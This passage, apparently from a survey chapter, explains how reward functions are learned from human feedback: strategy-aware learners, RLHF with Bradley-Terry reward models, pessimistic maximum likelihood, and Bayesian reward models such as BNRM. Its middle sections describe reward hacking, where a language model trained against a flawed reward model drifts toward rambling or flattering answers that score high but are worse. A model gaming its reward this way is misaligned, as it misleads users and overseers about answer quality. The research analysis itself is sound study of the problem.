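Robert Loftin and colleagues extended this idea to silence, from which COACH learns nothing. Their strategy-aware learner has parameters for how often a teacher comments on good and bad actions, which it can estimate along with the desired behaviour. Suppose a teacher praises 80% of good actions but criticises only 20% of bad ones. If an action is equally likely to be good or bad and she stays silent, there is an 80% chance that it was bad. If a teacher mostly criticises, silence means that the action was probably good.

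MacGlashan and colleagues point out that both of these Bayesian methods assume feedback doesn't depend on the learner's current behaviour. A teacher who stops praising an action because the learner has mastered it violates this assumption, and a strategy-aware learner that expects regular praise may interpret her silence as criticism.

Teachers may even give answers that are false if taken literally. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2019) study a learner that tries one option at a time and asks whether it was good. A teacher who plans ahead may say yes to a poor option because similar options are much better. The learner assumes a mixture of teachers who answer literally and teachers who plan, and estimates the proportions from the answers. In simulations and a user study, giving the learner a model of the teacher improved learning.

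### Choosing examples and environments

A teacher who knows the answer can also speed up a literal learner. Suppose our driver would accept a detour of up to one and a half minutes to avoid a left turn, but the learner thinks her limit could be anywhere from 0 to 8 minutes. The learner's best yes-or-no question is whether she would accept a four-minute detour, and either answer rules out half the range. If she instead volunteers that she would rather turn left than drive two extra minutes, she rules out three quarters of it.

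*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) measured this advantage in simulations with error-free comparisons. To reach a set accuracy, a learner needed about 1.6 rounds per reward feature when it chose its own questions and about 0.8 when a teacher chose the comparisons. But the teacher has to know what the learner already knows. When four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, the figure rose to 1.1. It fell to 0.95 when the learner began each turn with a statement chosen to correct the new teacher's outdated beliefs about what it had learned. In a study with 101 people, such statements improved the learner's final accuracy only slightly.

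The choice of environment matters too. Larian and colleagues wrote a program that first picks the environments that add the most new constraints on the reward, then picks feedback within them. They generated 50 small grid worlds and 50 lava worlds, and kept ten of each for testing. With any of four types of feedback, the learned reward led to no loss in the test grid worlds and almost none in the test lava worlds. The same total amount of feedback picked at random led to larger losses. The program needed about 4 to 12 environments on average, depending on the task and the type of feedback.

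The simulated teacher made no mistakes, and the learner used a maximum-margin method, so these results don't compare Bayesian and maximum-likelihood estimates. The program also needs the true reward weights to pick its lessons, so its results indicate how much good teaching could achieve, not how well people would teach. Some signals were informative even when picked at random. In the lava worlds, the learner learned more from random emergency stops than from random comparisons, because the stops usually came just before the agent entered the lava.

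## Preference comparisons and reward models for language models

People who teach a language model rarely choose the examples. Developers usually show them two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a user asks who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The rater prefers the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that this may have changed.

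### Training on comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers that people wrote.
2. Ask raters to compare pairs of answers, and fit a reward model to their choices by maximum likelihood.
3. Train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Comparisons are useful because raters often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, especially for qualities such as tone or safety.

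The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score instead of predicting the next word. For prompt x and answer y, the reward is w · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the vector of activations just before this layer and w is the layer's weights. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 such activations for several models with about 7 billion parameters. If training changes only w, maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' activations. In practice, developers train the whole network, so the activations change too.

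Some developers ask raters to rank several answers at once. The Plackett-Luce model applies the Boltzmann formula first to the choice of the best answer, then to the choice of the best remaining answer, and so on. For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead split each ranking of K answers into K(K − 1)/2 separate pairwise comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that both methods converge, but that maximizing the likelihood of the whole ranking gives more precise estimates from large samples. In their simulations, this advantage was larger for rankings of nine answers than of four.

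The third stage maximises

average reward − τ × KL(π, π_ref)

where π is the language model in training and π_ref is the model from the first stage. (Many papers write β instead of τ.) The KL penalty discourages answers that the original model would rarely give. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ). As Zeng and colleagues point out, this is the choice formula for someone with a default policy, which described the driver who turned left out of habit.

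### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a language model gives three kinds of answer. The reward model scores plain and helpful answers correctly, but greatly overrates rambling ones:

| Answer | Share before training | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful | 39.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Rambling | 0.1% | −2 | 3 |

Only one answer in a thousand gets the wrong score, so a test on typical answers would hardly reveal the problem. But the language model learns to give more of whatever scores highly, and a smaller τ lets it move further from its original behaviour:

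| τ | Share of rambling answers | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| 0.33 | 48% | 1.93 | −0.49 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 2.96 | −1.95 |

The estimated reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises and then falls. Leo Gao and colleagues observed this pattern, called overoptimisation, in language models in 2022. Common symptoms include answers that are too long or flatter the user.

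Random errors cause a similar problem even if the reward model is right on average. Suppose all answers are equally good and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring answer out of 10 is overrated by about 1.5 on average, and the best-scoring out of 1,000 by about 3.2. A maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) doesn't show which high scores have little evidence behind them. A posterior mean avoids this overrating on average if the prior and the noise model are right, because it moves poorly supported estimates towards the prior.

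### Being cautious without a prior

Collecting more comparisons does not help if they cover the wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example of four possible answers. To make their example concrete, suppose an invented citation is worth −1 and a friendly tone is worth 0.1. Raters compare the first two answers in the table below 9,999 times, but the second and third only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favoring the worse answer. If it does, the learner's only evidence about invented citations is that they are good, and the MLE gives them the highest weight allowed.

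| Answer | True reward | MLE | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation, friendly | −0.9 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| Invented citation, plain | −1 | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| No citation, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No citation, friendly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

A policy that maximises the estimated reward picks the first answer, which is worse than the best one by 1. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27, however often raters compare the first two answers. (The theorem gives a looser bound of 0.1.)

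Yet the MLE converges by Zhu and colleagues' measure, the average squared error in the reward gap over the comparisons in the data. The citation weight affects only one comparison in 10,000, so even a large error in it barely changes this average. However, a language model trained on this reward can give the answers that raters almost never compared.

Their remedy, pessimistic maximum likelihood, has four steps:

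1. Find the MLE.
2. Keep all the weights that are close enough to it, by the same measure of error, for the set to contain the true weights with high probability.
3. Score each policy by its lowest value over this set.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

In the example, one comparison provides so little information about invented citations that their weight could be strongly negative. The friendly answer without a citation therefore scores best in the last column of the table, which uses 95% limits. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's loss after n comparisons shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the data cover the features of the best answer. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They also simulated their example with 10 to 500 comparisons, and the results matched the theory.

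A learner that used the posterior mean would still prefer invented citations, because with a standard normal prior on the citation weight, the one misleading comparison gives a posterior mean of 0.41. To avoid them, the learner needs either a rule that penalises uncertainty or a prior belief that invented citations are bad.

The penalty should reflect uncertainty about reward gaps, because comparisons provide no information about the absolute level of a reward. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure each answer's features relative to a reference, such as the most common feature vector in the data. Their algorithm needs fixed features and a linear reward, so developers can't apply it directly to a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty has a similar effect, because it keeps answers close to those that raters have compared. But the KL penalty doesn't depend on how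 much evidence there is for each score, and the example with rambling answers shows that it can be too weak.

### Bayesian reward models

Bayesian REX, a 2020 method by Brown and colleagues for Atari games, adds up each demonstration's features once and can then test a new set of final-layer weights with a few multiplications. Standard Bayesian IRL would have taken more than ten hours of training to produce a single sample.

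Because 66 comparisons per game were too few to learn good features from, Brown and colleagues also trained the network on tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting the next screen. The resulting rewards could detect some deception. In Beam Rider, one person pretended to play by moving and shooting while trying not to hit any enemies. This game got an average predicted return of 8.4, compared with 10.7 for a game by a genuine but poor player. The true scores were 176 and 396, respectively.

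In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), Adam Yang and colleagues applied Bayesian inference to language models' reward models using a Laplace approximation. This replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the mode, whose width is determined by the curvature of the log-posterior there. For the teacher who picked A in eight comparisons out of ten, the Gaussian has a mode of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.57. Developers can compute the approximation after ordinary training, but it describes only the region around one peak of the posterior.

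Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, use the prior to change what the reward model learns. Their model, BNRM, works like this:

1. A language model reads the prompt and the answer, and outputs a probability distribution for each of a set of features that cannot be negative.
2. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. The weights cannot be negative either, and they have distributions of their own.
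3. The priors favour values near zero, so that only a few features matter for each answer and only a few weights matter overall.
4. Training uses variational inference, with a coefficient η that sets the strength of the priors.

The aim is to suppress features such as length, which may predict raters' choices without being what they value. The table shows how often reward models built on Gemma 2B, a small language model, gave the preferred answer the higher score. The training data came from Unified Feedback, and the other three benchmarks use different data.

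| Method | Training comparisons | Unified Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.5% |
| Maximum likelihood, ensemble | 40,000 | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 65.2% |
| BNRM | 40,000 | 74.2% | 83.6% | 75.2% | 72.5% |
| Maximum likelihood | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% | 68.2% |
| BNRM | 400,000 | 77.0% | 86.4% | 76.1% | 73.2% |

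BNRM trained on 40,000 comparisons did better than maximum likelihood trained on ten times as many. Its advantage was smaller with better starting models. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model that already scored 93.1% on RewardBench, the gain was only half a point.

BNRM's scores also depended less on answer length. Duan and colleagues tested this on questions where the worse answer was longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.49 with maximum likelihood and 0.12 with BNRM.

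These gains may not come from keeping a posterior, since BNRM also restricts the features and weights. InfoRM, which compresses the features differently, came close to BNRM on HHH Alignment and RewardBench when trained on the same 40,000 comparisons.

The evidence that BNRM leads to better language models is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two language models on its rewards and report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 percentage points over eight benchmarks. But the individual scores in their table average out to gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points. About two thirds of the larger gain comes from a single trivia benchmark. For the second model, four of the five rival methods have a higher average than BNRM.

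Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers. On average, they preferred the BNRM-trained model's answer in 51% of pairs and the original model's in 31%. This is evidence that the training helped, but not that BNRM's rewards were better than maximum-likelihood ones.

### Averaging can reward uncertainty

Bayesian inference does not by itself make a learner cautious. The KL penalty does not depend on the reward, so if the learner averages the RLHF objective over its posterior, only the mean reward matters, as in the mean-reward theorem. The learner gives an answer no bonus or penalty for having an uncertain reward.

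Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a different result by treating the choice of an answer as a Bayesian inference problem:

1. The best policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/τ). This has the form of Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/τ) as the likelihood that the answer is "optimal".
2. If the reward is uncertain, average this likelihood over the posterior, which gives E[exp(r/τ)].
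3. Find the single reward that would lead to the same policy. It is τ log E[exp(r/τ)].
4. For a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the average in step 2 is exp(m/τ + v/(2τ²)). The effective reward is therefore m + v/(2τ).

Uncertainty now raises the effective reward. The same is true of other distributions, because the exponential function is convex, so high rewards add more to the average than low ones take away. (For exp(r/τ) to be a probability, the highest possible reward has to be zero. A Gaussian has no highest value, so the interpretation is informal in that case.)

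For a cautious version, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who can replace the posterior with a worse distribution of rewards. The adversary pays τ times the KL divergence between the two. The worst case is then −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)], which for a Gaussian is m − v/(2τ). The table compares the three rules for τ = 0.25:

| Answer | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Average the objective | Average the likelihood | Assume an adversary |
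|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Unusual | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A learner that averages the likelihood prefers the unusual answer, even though that answer has a lower expected reward. All three rules can use the same posterior, so the results differ only because the rules use it differently.

The adversarial formula also connects several rules that developers already use with ensembles of reward models. It approaches the ensemble's mean score as τ grows and the lowest score as τ shrinks. If the scores are Gaussian, it gives the common rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

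This last rule can be too pessimistic. If five reward models score an answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1, and τ is 0.25, the exact formula gives −0.6, but the Gaussian version gives −2.2, which is lower than any of the five scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because these give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

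The paper reports no experiments. For simplicity, it uses the same τ for the KL penalty and the adversary, although the two have different purposes. If every model in an ensemble overrates long answers by the same amount, the variance is zero and none of these rules corrects the error.

### Training with uncertain scores

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because two reward models whose scores differ by a constant for each prompt rank the answers to that prompt the same way.

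They use the variance of the scores, v, to decide how far the language model may move from its original behaviour. The usual training objective for an answer is the reward minus log(π/π_ref). Theirs is

reward − v × log(π/π_ref)

In a simple simulation with three options, a policy that ignored the variance had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware method.

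Banerjee and colleagues then trained 80 language models with each method for each source of rewards. The table shows how often training left a model worse than it had been at the start, for four of the seven combinations they tested:

| Language model | Source of rewards | Usual training | Variance-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
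| Mistral 7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

The average reward did not differ significantly between the two methods in any test. The benefit was that fewer training runs went badly.

However, the variance-aware method may also have had a stronger penalty overall. In the last three rows, a language model gave each answer a range of scores between 1 and 100. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which multiplies the penalty in the objective above by 33. A stronger penalty would make training runs more alike even if it ignored differences in uncertainty, but Banerjee and colleagues compared their method only with usual training.

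Their formula for the best policy, which makes it proportional to π_ref × exp(reward/(cv)) for a constant c, also needs a correction. The exact solution to their problem has (reward − b)/(cv) in the exponent, where b is a baseline that makes the probabilities add up to one. Without b, adding ten points to every reward would change the policy, even though all preferences would stay the same.

### When raters disagree

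The ranges in those tests were meant to represent differences of opinion, which are not the same as uncertainty about a single reward. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer to a long one by 2 units, and the other 40% prefer the long answer by 4. With β = 1, the short answer wins 54% of comparisons, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons gives it an advantage of 0.14. But if we can compare rewards between people, the long answer is better by 0.4 on average. The model underrates strong preferences because each comparison counts equally, however much the rater cares.

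Maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference both give this result if the model uses one reward for all raters. After 10,000 comparisons, the 95% interval for the advantage runs from about 0.10 to 0.18, although no rater has a preference near that range. A learner could fit a separate reward for each group, but it would need a record of who made each comparison, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each group.

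Accidental errors are easier to deal with. Label smoothing modifies maximum likelihood by treating each label as if it had a small probability of being wrong, which keeps the estimated reward gap finite even when every rater agrees. In the tests by Duan and colleagues with 40,000 comparisons and Gemma 2B, label smoothing improved accuracy on only one of the four benchmarks.

BNRM was less sensitive to label noise than maximum likelihood. When the researchers corrupted 40% of the labels, it was about as accurate as maximum likelihood with 10 to 20% corrupted. On RewardBench, BNRM with 1,000 comparisons matched maximum likelihood with 20,000.

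Raters may also judge an answer's tone without checking its facts. In the robotics user study of *Asking Smarter Questions*, telling people which features to focus on made the inferred rewards more accurate. So did discarding what the robot had inferred about features people neglected.

### Inferring a language model's own objective

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, treat a language model as the teacher and try to infer the objective it was trained on. In their main test, they trained language models with RLHF to avoid toxic text, using the scores of a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover this reward from the models' behaviour:

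1. Give the original model and the trained model the same prompts, and treat the trained model's answer as the preferred one in each pair.
2. Fit a Bradley-Terry model with a Gaussian prior and a linear reward, using variational inference.
3. Split the data into five rounds, and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.
4. Check where the reward is uncertain.
5. Train the original model on the posterior mean reward, and compare the result with training on the true reward.

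With Llama-3.2-1B, the inferred reward clearly separated toxic from non-toxic text, and its predicted probabilities were well calibrated. When Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the reward from any of rounds two to five, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. Training on the first-round reward led to overoptimisation, and the model gave repetitive, off-topic answers that avoided toxic words but made little sense. In a second test on helpfulness, the inferred reward picked the preferred answer in about 73% of pairs.

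Bou and colleagues also separate uncertainty about the reward from uncertainty about which answer a rater will choose. Suppose a learner gives each of two answers a 50% chance of being preferred, which is one bit of uncertainty. If it assigns probability 1 to the answers being equally good, all of this uncertainty is about the rater's choice, and more data won't reduce it. If it instead assigns equal probability to each answer being far better, so that the better one would be chosen 99% of the time, about 0.92 bits are uncertainty about the reward, and more comparisons could remove almost all of that part.

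They use the second kind of uncertainty to flag unfamiliar text. The variance of the inferred reward correlated at 0.989 with a measure of how far a text was from the training data. But this is weak evidence that the variance reveals errors in the inferred reward, because with a linear reward and a Gaussian posterior, the variance increases as a text's features become more extreme, whether or not the inferred reward is wrong.

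The paper also uses the shrinking posterior as evidence that the true reward is becoming clearer. The logarithm of the determinant of the posterior covariance, a measure of the posterior's volume, was −196 after inference in a single round and −897 after sequential inference. If the features are the model's 2,048 activations, the standard deviation of a typical weight is only about 16% smaller after sequential inference. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five rounds, so the difference must come from the approximation or from different amounts of data.

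More data could also explain why training worked better after the first round. Bou and colleagues did not train a language model on a maximum-likelihood reward fitted to the same comparisons, so their results don't show whether the Bayesian method prevented overoptimisation.
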